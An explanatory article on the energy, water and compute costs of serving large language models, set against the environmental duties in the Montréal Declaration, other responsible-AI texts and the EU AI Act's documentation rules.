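# Sustainability of large language model deployment: energy and compute efficiency as a responsible-AI concern

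## How serving a language model uses energy

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. A company trains the model once on a very large body of text, then runs it for users for months or years. Running the model, called *serving* or *inference*, happens in data centres. It requires electricity to power the chips, more electricity and often water to cool them, and hardware that has to be made and eventually scrapped.

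In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, about 1.5% of global electricity use. It projects 950 terawatt-hours for 2030. Consumption in data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50% in 2025, even though the agency estimates that the energy needed for a single AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year recently.

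Several public declarations, including the Montréal Declaration, treat the environmental impact of AI as an ethical matter, and making the system more efficient is the obvious response. We need to know where the energy goes to work out what a commitment to responsible AI requires about energy, and how far efficiency helps to meet it. A single prompt is the easiest place to start.

### One prompt, from arrival to answer

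When a user sends a question, software in the data centre splits the text into *tokens*, the units a model reads and writes, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. A scheduler then passes the tokens to one or more *accelerators*, the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic. These are usually graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Their memory already holds the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training.

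In the first stage, *prefill*, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass. For each token, it computes two sets of numbers, a key and a value, and stores them in the *KV cache*. When the model later generates a new token, it compares that token with the stored keys to find which earlier parts of the text are relevant, then uses the corresponding values. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire conversation for every token it added.

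In the next phase, *decode*, the model generates one token at a time, feeding each back in as input to produce the next, until the answer is complete. Each token depends on the ones before it, so ordinary decoding cannot generate them all at once. A 500-token answer takes about 500 passes through the model, compared with one for the prompt.

The prefill stage is limited by arithmetic and keeps the chip's processing units fully busy. Decode is limited by memory, so the chip spends most of its time fetching weights and cache entries and comparatively little calculating with them. *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that prefill therefore draws high power for a short time, while decode draws lower power for much longer.

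Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a device uses electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a device that draws one watt for an hour uses one watt-hour (Wh), or 3,600 joules. As an illustration, if prefill draws 700 watts for 0.2 seconds and decode draws 400 watts for 10 seconds, prefill uses 140 joules (0.04 Wh) and decode uses 4,000 joules (1.1 Wh). Decode uses almost thirty times as much energy despite drawing less power, because it lasts much longer.

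### Why long answers dominate

*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that prefill, the stage that processes the prompt, used a negligible share of the energy even when the prompt grew from 16 to 2,048 tokens and the answer stayed at 256. When the answer's length varied, energy use rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of output tokens (R² = 0.999, where 1 is an exact fit).

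Serving a language model takes a lot of energy because it moves so much data between memory and processor. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights that uses all of them for every token reads about 70 gigabytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for a 500-token answer if the model serves one user at a time. Mixture-of-experts models activate only part of their weights for each token and so read much less, which is one reason a model's advertised size is a poor guide to its energy use.

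Each pass also uses more energy as the answer gets longer, because the cache it must read keeps growing. *Towards Green AI* (2026) measured energy use token by token for ten models on software-development tasks and found that the last tokens took up to 20% more energy than the first. Three of the models also kept generating text after finishing the task, and this text was later discarded. Stopping them in time cut energy use by up to 89%.

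Much of the extra energy used by *reasoning modes*, in which a model writes long intermediate working before it replies, comes from their longer output. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) ran 44 model configurations with reasoning off and then on, keeping the weights and hardware the same. Reasoning increased energy use about 3.7-fold on average. Agents, which call a model many times to complete one task, generate still more tokens. According to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), long outputs from reasoning modes and agents can account for a disproportionate share of total energy demand.

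The assumption that long answers dominate energy use is a sound starting point for a chatbot that gets short questions, but not for a tool that reads contracts and replies "yes" or "no". A prompt of 2,048 tokens is a few pages of text, and users now attach whole reports, while agents carry long histories from one step to the next. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) argues that earlier work, by concentrating on output tokens, has left the growing energy use of prefill underexplored. A long prompt also increases the energy used in decode, because the model has to read a larger cache for each output token.

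### Why a busy accelerator uses less energy per token

In practice, large providers rarely give one user a whole accelerator. They use *batching*, in which the chip processes many users' requests together and each reading of the weights serves the whole batch. In the example above, reading the 70 gigabytes of weights once can produce 32 tokens for 32 people instead of one token for one person. Each request still needs its own KV cache, but the requests share the largest single use of energy, reading the weights. Modern systems use *continuous batching*, which adds a waiting request as soon as another finishes, so the batch stays full.

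Processing requests in a batch raises a chip's power draw much less than its output. Suppose a chip serving one request draws 400 watts and produces 50 tokens a second, which is 8 joules per token. With 32 requests, the same chip might draw 600 watts and produce 1,200 tokens a second, or 0.5 joules per token. The energy for a 500-token answer drops from 4,000 joules to 250, though each user's answer arrives somewhat more slowly, at 37.5 tokens a second instead of 50. These figures are illustrative, but the direction is well established. In tests of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B reported in *Understanding Efficiency* (2026), energy per output token fell rapidly as the batch grew, with the largest gains in decode.

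The gains from batching stop when memory runs out. Every request in a batch keeps its own cache on the accelerator, so a long conversation can take the space of several short ones. As the shorter requests in a finite job finish, the remaining long ones may also run in a smaller batch on a chip that still draws high power. Yang and Armour describe both effects, and under heavy batched load they found that late tokens used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as early ones, a much larger penalty than the 20% in *Towards Green AI*. Long answers therefore use more energy because they need more passes and leave less room for other requests to share the chip.

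A model has no fixed energy use per token. Yang and Armour found two models that generated nearly the same number of tokens on the same chip but differed 23-fold in energy. Energy per token also changes with the hardware, the batch size and the length of the conversations, so *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) rightly insists that a comparison specify both the deployment and the equipment whose energy is counted.

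Servers also use energy while idle. Demand varies through the day, and a provider that wants fast replies at the busiest hour must keep spare machines switched on at quiet ones. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, assumes in its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. On that assumption, a server rated at 10 kilowatts uses 20 kilowatt-hours in ten idle hours. The laboratory also assumes that in 2030 AI servers will run at 80% of their computing capability when training models and 20% when serving them. Its projections are sensitive to these modelling assumptions. Raising both the idle power and the serving utilisation to 30% increases its projection for all US data centres in 2030 from 649 to 782 terawatt-hours.

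### From the chip to the building: PUE and WUE

A data centre uses electricity for cooling as well as computing, and the equipment that distributes power loses some of it as heat. *Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) measures this overhead as the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. If the computers use 1 kilowatt-hour, the data centre uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours at a PUE of 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatt-hours at a PUE of 1.6.

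Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The IEA gives a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 for the best very large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 for older sites or those that companies run for themselves. Moving a given workload from a site with a PUE of 1.6 to one with a PUE of 1.2 cuts the overhead energy by two-thirds and the total by a quarter. A low PUE shows only that the building wastes little, because the ratio counts electricity used by idle servers the same way as electricity used for useful work.

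Counting only the energy of the accelerator chips understates the energy of a service. In Google's measurements of its own production systems, cited by Yang and Armour, total serving energy was roughly 1.7 times the energy used by the active accelerators. The rest went to ordinary processors and memory, machines held in reserve, and the building's overhead. A figure's *measurement boundary* is the set of things it includes, and two accurate figures for the same model can differ by that factor if their boundaries differ.

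*Water usage effectiveness* (WUE), the water counterpart of PUE, is the number of litres a data centre uses on site for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. At an assumed WUE of 1 litre per kilowatt-hour, a task that uses 0.5 Wh of computing energy takes half a millilitre of water. WUE leaves out the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) counts this water among the costs that reported figures usually omit.

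### Training once, serving every day

Training a model uses a large amount of energy once. Bahi and colleagues list published estimates of 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and 433 for BLOOM, an open model of similar size. Serving a model uses little energy at first, but the total grows for as long as people use the model.

Serving a model can quickly use more energy than training it did. *UN Scientists* (2026), UN University's announcement of a study of AI's carbon, water and land footprints, cites estimates of 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours for training GPT-4 and about 383 gigawatt-hours a year for answering ChatGPT's prompts. At that rate, serving uses as much energy in seven to ten weeks as the training run did. This comparison gives only an order of magnitude, because it sets the training of one older model against traffic that newer models now handle.

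Estimates of how AI's energy use splits between training and inference vary widely. Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021 to inference, and Meta reported 65% for a language model in 2022, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (2025) records older estimates of 35% to 60%, which predate the mass use of chatbots. More recent estimates are higher. The UN University researchers put inference at 80 to 90% of AI's energy use. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of nearly 90% over a model's life from Amazon Web Services, which sells computing for inference. The IEA judges that the balance has "shifted decisively from training to inference" but gives no percentage.

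Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development, with a larger share going to research in 2024. Epoch AI also estimates, from press reports, that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference.

Much of the gap comes from what counts as training. Before a company trains the model it will release, it runs experiments and trains many models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. If that ratio still held in 2025, when inference and research were about equal, inference would be roughly 91% of the total if only final runs count as training, and 50% if all research does. An inference share of 80 to 90% can therefore be right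 for a model even if the split is even for the company as a whole.

Computing capacity and spending are also different from energy use. If serving machines run at a much lower average load than training machines, as Berkeley Lab assumes, serving would use less than half of the electricity even with an equal number of chips. A provider with ChatGPT's traffic probably keeps its serving machines busier than average, but how much busier is not public. The IEA observes that no company that has published energy figures per prompt has given a comparable breakdown of how it will divide its planned capacity between training, text, video and agents.

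## What responsible-AI declarations ask for

Organisations that promise to run a language model responsibly usually commit to a published set of principles. Universities, governments and international bodies have issued many of these since 2017. Nearly all are voluntary, and their energy requirements differ widely. The Montréal Declaration (2018) sets one of the more demanding environmental goals, but that goal concerns the planet's total use of resources, while the declaration's duty about energy concerns efficiency. The same mismatch recurs in other declarations.

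### How the environment entered the Montréal Declaration

Université de Montréal launched the drafting of the Montréal Declaration on 3 November 2017. The preliminary text was based on seven values, according to the news agency Pressenza: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The environment was not among them. Over the next year, the organisers held about 15 workshops with more than 500 citizens, experts and representatives of interested groups, according to the declaration's website. A team of academics led by the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac, and including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, drew on these discussions to write ten principles. The university and Québec's public research funder published them on 4 December 2018, according to the launch notice from Mila, the Montréal AI institute.

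Citizens were the main reason the Montréal Declaration gained a separate environmental principle. Workshop participants complained about the energy used to store ever more data, about electronic waste and about devices designed to wear out. Some argued that self-driving cars should not displace walking and cycling. *Report Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence 2018* (2018) explains at length why the drafters concluded that the principle was unavoidable.

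Any person, company or public body can sign the Declaration, which sets no penalties. One clause requires people to report errors, security breaches and undesirable effects of AI systems to the authorities and to those affected, but no clause requires them to publish energy or emissions figures. The ten principles are not ranked, so sustainability, though listed last, counts for no less than privacy or fairness. Circumstances may give one principle more weight than another, and any interpretation must be coherent.

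### The tenth principle, clause by clause

Each principle is a general sentence followed by numbered clauses. The tenth requires people to develop and use AI systems so as to "ensure a strong environmental sustainability of the planet", and its four clauses specify what this involves.

Clause 1 requires hardware, data centres and other infrastructure to "aim for the greatest energy efficiency" and to aim to mitigate greenhouse gas emissions over their entire life cycle. The life cycle includes manufacture and disposal, so low-carbon electricity alone does not satisfy the clause.

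Under Clause 2, the aim must be for the same equipment to generate as little electrical and electronic waste as possible. Its owners must provide for maintenance, repair and recycling on the principles of the circular economy, which keeps materials in use instead of discarding them.

Clause 3 requires operators to minimise the impact of equipment on ecosystems and biodiversity at every stage, and specifically mentions resource extraction and final disposal. This is a stronger requirement than the one for efficiency, which operators only have to *aim* for, so an assessor who finds a data centre drawing on a stressed river can reasonably ask for more than evidence of good intentions.

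Under Clause 4, public and private actors must support the environmentally responsible development of AI systems to combat waste, build sustainable supply chains and reduce pollution. The clause sets no measurable target, but it is the only one addressed to the organisations that buy, sell and regulate AI.

The clauses can conflict, so an assessor has to apply them together. Suppose, for illustration, that a new server uses 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year less than the one it replaces, and that making it emitted two tonnes of CO2. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the replacement saves two tonnes a year and offsets its manufacturing emissions in one year. On a hydroelectric grid at 30 grams, it saves 0.15 tonnes a year and takes about thirteen years to offset them, probably longer than anyone will keep the machine. Replacing the old server improves energy efficiency and creates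 waste on both grids, but on the hydroelectric grid it raises life-cycle emissions.

### Strong and weak sustainability

The Montréal Declaration's glossary defines "strong" sustainability as requiring resource use and polluting emissions to be compatible with the planet's environmental limits, the rate at which resources and ecosystems renew themselves, and a stable climate. Strong sustainability also rules out replacing lost natural resources with "artificial capital", meaning things people make.

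Weak sustainability allows manufactured assets, such as machines and buildings, to replace natural ones, such as forests and aquifers. Economists who defend it add both kinds together to measure a society's wealth, and consider development sustainable if the total does not shrink. A town that drains its aquifer but invests the proceeds in schools and factories of equal value meets this standard, but not the standard of strong sustainability, because nothing it has built does what the aquifer did.

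Companies often defend an AI service's footprint on the grounds that the service raises productivity. This is an argument from weak sustainability, since it sets a human-made benefit against an environmental loss, and a signatory of the Declaration cannot rely on it alone. Under strong sustainability, a company can argue that the service reduces emissions elsewhere, for example by helping a building use less heating, if the reduction is real, because this compares one environmental effect with another. The drafters supported such uses of AI but warned against "solutionism", the habit of optimising whatever a tool can optimise. Smoother car traffic, for instance, may tempt people to live further from work. They concluded that reducing AI's own footprint and using AI for environmental ends should go ahead together, so success at one does not excuse neglect of the other.

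### An efficiency duty under a planetary goal

Energy efficiency is useful output divided by energy used, but the planet's limits apply to totals. A service's total energy use is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks, so it falls only if energy per task shrinks by a larger factor than the number of tasks grows.

For example, a customer-service assistant that answers one million prompts a month at 0.5 Wh each uses 500 kWh a month. If an upgrade cuts this to 0.2 Wh per prompt, but the company adds the assistant to every page of its website and traffic rises to four million prompts, monthly use rises to 800 kWh. Efficiency has improved 2.5 times and consumption has risen by 60%, yet the company has met the energy requirement in clause 1. The IEA's estimates show the same pattern across the industry, with energy per task falling steeply while the total consumption of AI data centres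 has grown. Whether the efficiency gains caused any of that growth is a separate question that needs evidence about totals.

In its 2018 report, the Montréal Declaration team called rebound effects "the heart of a contradiction" between digital growth and climate targets, because people bought more devices and stored more data as devices became more efficient. The glossary defines a rebound effect as an increase in use that is *more than proportional* to the efficiency gain, whereas the usual definition includes cases where extra use cancels only part of the saving. The term appears in none of the ten principles, so a signatory who reads only those would not learn that efficiency can fail in this way.

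The clause also doesn't specify what the ratio should measure. Suppose one model answers a question in 500 tokens at 0.5 joules per token, and a second uses 2,000 tokens, including its working, at 0.3 joules per token. The second uses less energy per token but more per question, 600 joules against 250. A provider can therefore satisfy the wording of the clause by choosing whichever ratio makes its product look best. Energy per completed task is the best choice for most deployments, because it is closest to what the user wanted.

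The emissions part of the clause comes closer to a total, but "mitigate" doesn't specify an amount or a baseline. No single chatbot can exceed the planet's limits, and an assessor judging a deployment against the principle's opening sentence has to supply what the clauses omit.

A company could set its reduction target by borrowing the pace of climate targets. According to UN reports the drafters cited, global emissions, then a little over 50 billion tonnes a year, had to fall by 10 billion tonnes by 2030 to hold warming to 2°C, or by 20 billion to hold it to 1.5°C. Those are cuts of roughly 20% and 40%. At the same pace, a company that emitted 1,000 tonnes in 2018 would have had to reach 800 or 600 tonnes by 2030. Global emissions have not fallen since, so the cuts needed now are steeper.

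This works for a company but not for a new service, which starts from zero and can only grow. Strong sustainability allows that growth if something else shrinks, because the limits apply to the sum of all activities. The organisation's total is therefore the sensible unit. A deployer can let its assistant grow if it can show that the assistant replaced a more polluting activity, or that the organisation's other emissions fell by at least as much.

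### Models and software

The first three clauses all cover AI hardware, its digital infrastructure, and the objects on which it relies, such as data centres. They don't mention the model or the software that serves it. Yet the Declaration's glossary defines an AI system as any computing system using AI algorithms, "whether it's software, a connected object or a robot", so the drafters had a term that covers software and chose a narrower one for these clauses.

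This is a large gap for language models. Yang and Armour found that the choice of model and the use of reasoning mode can each multiply energy use on the same hardware. A deployer can run an oversized model in reasoning mode for every question, inside an excellent data centre, and still satisfy a literal reading of the first three clauses.

In 2018 the drafters were thinking largely of phones, sensors and connected household objects, which probably explains the wording. They noted that about 90% of a phone's climate impact came from making it. They expected AI to do its greatest environmental damage indirectly, by making digital services more attractive and devices obsolete sooner.

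The principle is best read as covering the choice of model, even though its detailed clauses omit it. Its opening sentence governs the development and use of AI systems as a whole, clause 4 also refers to AI systems rather than hardware, and the Declaration is meant to be interpreted coherently. The policy recommendations in the 2018 report support this reading. Recommendation 8 calls for accessible environmental audits of AI systems, and for software companies to adopt eco-design that accounts for the full life cycle and the risk of rebound. It also calls for green electricity, provided that AI does not divert it from the essential needs of local people. These recommendations are offered as examples and addressed mainly to organisations in Québec and Canada. Signing the Declaration does not commit an organisation to them, so a signatory would do well to state whether it accepts them.

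### What other declarations add

Under UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle should reduce its environmental impact, "including but not limited to its carbon footprint". More important for language models, the choice to use AI, and the choice of method, should be justified as appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim. The chapter on the environment adds that states should ensure AI developers and users favour methods that use less data, energy and other resources, and that AI should not be used where the environmental harm would be disproportionate.

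Efficiency means doing a given task with the least energy, whereas proportionality first requires deciding whether the task needs a language model. A shop that uses a large model to tell customers its opening hours may run that model very efficiently and still fail the proportionality test, because a line of text on a web page would do. The weakness of proportionality is that it requires a judgement about what an aim is worth. UNESCO does not say how to weigh a kilowatt-hour against a user's convenience, so two honest assessors could disagree.

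The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), from an expert group appointed by the European Commission, list societal and environmental well-being as one of seven requirements. They call for a critical look at resource use, "opting for less harmful choices". Their example is energy consumption during training, which made sense in 2019, when few people used language models every day. The accompanying checklist also covers ways to measure the impact of deployment and use.

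Governments, companies and civil-society groups concluded the *Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI for the SDGs* in June 2025 to support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It addresses AI systems, not only hardware, and holds that developers and deployers should "maximize energy efficiency and environmental sustainability" throughout the value chain. It also covers water, carbon and material footprints, and commits its endorsers to align the use of AI with the Paris climate agreement. Like Montréal's declaration, it sets a limit in its general statement, here on total emissions, and a ratio in its working part, here energy efficiency.

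The OECD's AI principles cover this subject in much less detail. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted them in 2019 and revised them in May 2024, partly to add an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. The current text of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists sustainability among the good outcomes that stakeholders should pursue with trustworthy AI, alongside creativity, inclusion and growth. That principle doesn't mention the energy that AI itself uses, so a company could meet it by pointing to a model that helps to protect forests.

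The OECD's detailed environmental guidance is in a separate document for governments, the *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Digital Technologies and the Environment* (2025), so checking a deployment only against the OECD's AI principles would miss it. The guidance covers AI systems and software as well as equipment. It recommends that governments assess effects over the whole life cycle, including rebound effects, and encourage companies to measure and report their impact regularly.

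The most practical text on measurement is the *Generative AI Profile* (2024), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that lists environmental impact among twelve risks. It suggests estimating the energy and water used in training, fine-tuning and deployment, checking whether extra effort in training would save resources during deployment, and verifying that carbon offsets work. It sets no limits on energy or water use. The profile also depends on political support. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to climate change from the risk framework on which the profile builds.

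None of these texts binds a company directly. Binding rules come from legislation and from technical standards that contracts require. "Must" in the Montréal Declaration has no more legal force than "should" in UNESCO's recommendation. UNESCO's text arguably has more practical weight, because more than 190 countries adopted it and can build it into their laws and purchasing. The Hamburg text states that it is not legally binding. Its published endorsers include several European governments, UN agencies, Tata Consultancy Services and the German AI company Aleph Alpha, but no large American AI developer.

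### How common the principle is

Sustainability was a rare theme in early AI ethics documents. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents and found it in 14, compared with 73 for transparency and 68 for fairness or justice. Only dignity and solidarity were rarer. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by a Harvard team led by Jessica Fjeld, identified eight themes, including privacy, accountability and human control, in 36 prominent documents. None of the eight was environmental.

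These surveys predate UNESCO's recommendation, the OECD's revision and the mass use of chatbots, so the share is probably higher now. They also count mentions, which is a crude measure because a document that lists "the planet" among AI's beneficiaries can count the same as one that sets duties about electronic waste.

The large AI companies mostly leave sustainability out of their AI principles. Microsoft's six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Neither Google's seven AI objectives nor OpenAI's charter, both published in 2018, included an environmental goal. The business software company Salesforce is an exception, as its 2023 guidelines for generative AI include sustainability as one of five commitments and favour models of the right size over the largest available.

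A company can have an environmental policy even if its AI principles don't mention the environment. Microsoft and Google both publish annual environmental reports and have company-wide climate targets. But when the environmental policy is separate, a review that follows Microsoft's six AI principles can approve a new feature without anyone estimating its energy use, because the people who manage buildings and buy electricity are responsible for energy.

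Companies have been more willing to join coalitions. In February 2025, France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union launched the Sustainable AI Coalition with over 100 partners, including 37 technology companies, according to UNEP's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The coalition advocates common methods of measurement, life-cycle analysis that covers hardware as well as software from data collection to maintenance, and disclosure of the impact of individual products. Members support these aims, but joining does not oblige them to publish any figures.

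### Whether energy is an AI-ethics matter

Some people doubt that energy use belongs in responsible AI. They mainly argue that a kilowatt-hour does the same harm whatever it powers. If electricity is too dirty, governments should tax carbon, cap emissions or build cleaner power stations, which would affect all electricity use equally, whether by steelworks, air conditioners or chatbots. Special scrutiny for AI looks arbitrary when all the world's data centres, most of whose work is not AI, use about 1.5% of global electricity.

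The European Union caps total emissions from its power stations and lets their owners trade permits. If a chatbot uses less electricity, power stations need fewer permits. In the simplest version of the scheme, someone else buys the spare permits, so the chatbot's operator saves money but total emissions stay the same. Another concern is that people who audit AI for bias or privacy rarely know much about power grids, so adding an energy section to their form may produce only a reassuring paragraph.

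The argument for including energy rests partly on fairness. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), records that participants in the agency's discussions thought sustainability should be "a core principle of responsible AI, not a side issue". One reason it gives is that many of the regions most vulnerable to climate change are among those least responsible for AI's environmental burden. Responsible-AI frameworks already deal with harm to people who did not choose a system and do not benefit from it. For example, the Montréal Declaration's principle of equity requires acceptable working conditions at every step from mining to recycling.

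A second reason is that people who build and deploy AI make choices that no energy regulator sees. A regulator can price electricity but cannot tell whether a support chatbot needs reasoning mode. Someone who knows the system's purpose has to decide that, and the same person is usually responsible for its safety and fairness. The Montréal drafters observed that features designed to capture attention weaken users' autonomy and increase energy use, so a single design change can help with both.

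The cap argument is sound but applies narrowly. Many countries that host data centres have no binding cap on power-station emissions, and no such cap covers cooling water, metal mining or discarded hardware. The price argument weakens when the person choosing how to use a model does not pay for the extra energy, as with a user on a flat monthly subscription who pays nothing more for a long answer. It also weakens when a supplier publishes no energy figures, because deployers then cannot compare the energy use of its models.

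The more convincing view is that energy and climate policy should determine how clean the electricity is and how much pollution a society allows. Responsible AI should then cover what only the provider and deployer can decide: whether to use a model, which one, with what default settings, and what to disclose. On this view, an AI audit that only confirms a low power usage effectiveness (PUE) misses those decisions and checks something the data center's operator already has a financial reason to keep low.

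Companies may still treat "responsible" as another word for "efficient". *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) argues that AI's climate impact also depends on business incentives, government policy and social norms, and that a narrow focus on direct emissions misrepresents the footprint and limits what anyone can do about it. Assessors therefore need to ask about a company's growth plans as well as its hardware. For example, a company that pays its product team by the number of prompts gives the team a reason to increase usage, which could offset the energy its engineers save.

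### Turning the clauses into questions

*Ethical reflection guide on AIS* (Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux, 2021) contains a questionnaire based on the Declaration and written for Obvia, a Québec-based research network on the social effects of AI. Its section on sustainable development has three questions: whether the system can help protect the environment, whether it can harm the environment, and whether the team has tried to reduce the energy use and emissions of the system's operation. Teams choose an answer from "A lot" to "No", with options for "Don't know" and "Not applicable", and can then propose improvements.

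The guide works well for starting a discussion within a team. Its question about operation covers the whole system, including data transfer and storage, while the Declaration's energy clause covers only equipment. The guide is less useful for checking a commitment, because the customer-service company in the example above could honestly answer that it had tried "A lot" to reduce energy in a year when its consumption rose by 60%.

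An assessor therefore needs questions that must be answered with a number or a document. The table below covers the tenth principle's opening sentence and its four clauses, and adds a row for the choice of model and software.

| Part of the principle | Question for the assessor | Evidence that would answer it | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence: strong sustainability | Did the service's total energy, emissions and water use rise or fall over the past year? If they rose, what did the service replace, or which of the organisation's other emissions fell? | Annual totals next to the per-task figures; a ceiling for the whole organisation | Deployer |
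| Clause 1: energy efficiency | How much energy does one completed task take, and what does the figure include? Which more efficient options did the team reject, and why? | Watt-hours per task with the measurement boundary stated; a record of the options tested | Model provider and data-centre operator |
| Clause 1: life-cycle emissions | What emissions come from making, running and disposing of the equipment, counted on the local grid's actual mix? | Location-based emissions; manufacturers' figures for embodied emissions | Data-centre operator and hardware makers |
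| Clause 2: waste and repair | How long do the accelerators stay in service, and what happens to them afterwards? | Replacement schedule, repair contracts, recycling records | Data-centre operator |
| Clause 3: ecosystems and extraction | Where do the water, land and minerals come from, and are any of those places already under stress? | Water use by site; land and biodiversity assessments; audits of mineral suppliers | Data-centre operator and hardware makers |
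| Clause 4: duties of public and private actors | What do the organisation's contracts require suppliers to disclose or reduce? | Purchasing criteria and contract terms | Deployer |
| Model and software (covered by the opening sentence and Recommendation 8) | Does the task need a language model, one of this size, and reasoning mode by default? | A test of a smaller model, or a simpler tool, on the same tasks | Deployer and model provider |

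## What laws and standards require

Model providers and data-centre operators hold much of the evidence an assessor needs. A deployer can ask for it, but what these companies disclose depends largely on what the law requires. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires model providers to document how much energy a model consumes, and its Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report the electricity and water that each large data centre uses. Neither law requires companies to tell the public or deployers how much energy a language model uses to answer prompts.

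### What a model provider must document

The AI Act's duties for providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which include the large language models behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which mainly gives companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The duty to document energy use did not change. According to the law firm Steptoe, the amendments do not suspend or defer obligations that already applied to model providers.

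Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to write technical documentation for each model, keep it up to date, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used.

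Officials must keep this documentation confidential. Article 53 requires providers to publish only a summary of the content used for training, which does not cover energy use.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model carries "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company that releases a mid-sized model under an open licence therefore does not have to report the model's energy use, even to a regulator. Anyone with suitable hardware can still run an open model and measure the energy it uses, which makes the exemption less important.

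Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a model provider that breaches this duty up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Whether energy used in serving counts

Annex XI doesn't specify whether "energy consumption of the model" means training, serving or both. The item appears in a list about the model and its development, which suggests training. But the preceding item covers computing resources "used to train the model", and the energy item has no such limit, so a lawyer could argue that the drafters meant more than training.

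The legal analysis *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) proposes interpreting the Act's reporting duty to include inference, with measurement at the server level. The news service MLex also describes the duty as covering both training and operations in *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026).

In practice, most large providers will follow the narrower approach of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply. In its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories commit to keeping documentation on each model, for which the code supplies a *Model Documentation Form*. On the form, providers report the energy used in training in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures. If a chip or cloud supplier withholds critical information, a provider can enter "N/A" but must disclose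 what kind of information it lacks.

The form's only measure for inference is a "benchmarked amount of computation", counted in arithmetic operations. The provider chooses a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and describes the task and the hardware. The form has no field for the energy used in inference. A deployer could expect one after reading *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the Dutch law firm AKD, which lists the form's energy heading as covering both training and inference.

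An operation count can't be reliably converted into energy use. Suppose a model needs 5.1 × 10¹⁷ operations to generate 100,000 tokens on a chip that draws 700 watts and can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chip never waited for data, it would finish in 510 seconds and use 3.6 joules per token. During decoding, however, the chip has to wait for data from memory. At a tenth of the speed and the same power, it would use 36 joules per token, but the provider would enter the same operation count on the form.

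Leaving inference energy out is reasonable for a provider that lets others run its model, because energy per token varies with the conditions of each deployment, which the provider can't know. It is not reasonable for a company that runs its model on servers it controls and sells access to it, because that company can meter its own service. Most deployers use models from this second kind of provider.

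The form also specifies who may see each entry. Training energy and inference computation are for the AI Office and national authorities, not companies that build on the model. The authorities receive these figures only after the AI Office makes a request that states its legal basis and covers no more than is strictly necessary. A provider can therefore follow the code without giving anyone an energy figure for serving, or making its training energy or inference computation public.

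A provider that does not follow the code must show that it complies by other adequate means. The code does not change the wording of Annex XI, so the AI Office could still read the annex more broadly and ask for data on the energy used to serve models.

### The missing method of measurement

Documented energy figures from different providers are hard to compare unless the providers measured the same things. The EU AI Act gives the Commission two ways to make them comparable. Under Article 53, it can adopt a delegated act, a type of secondary law, that sets out how to measure or calculate a model's energy use. Article 40 also requires it to ask Europe's standards bodies for documents on reducing the energy that high-risk systems use over their life cycle, and on the "energy-efficient development" of general-purpose models. The part on general-purpose models again covers development, not serving.

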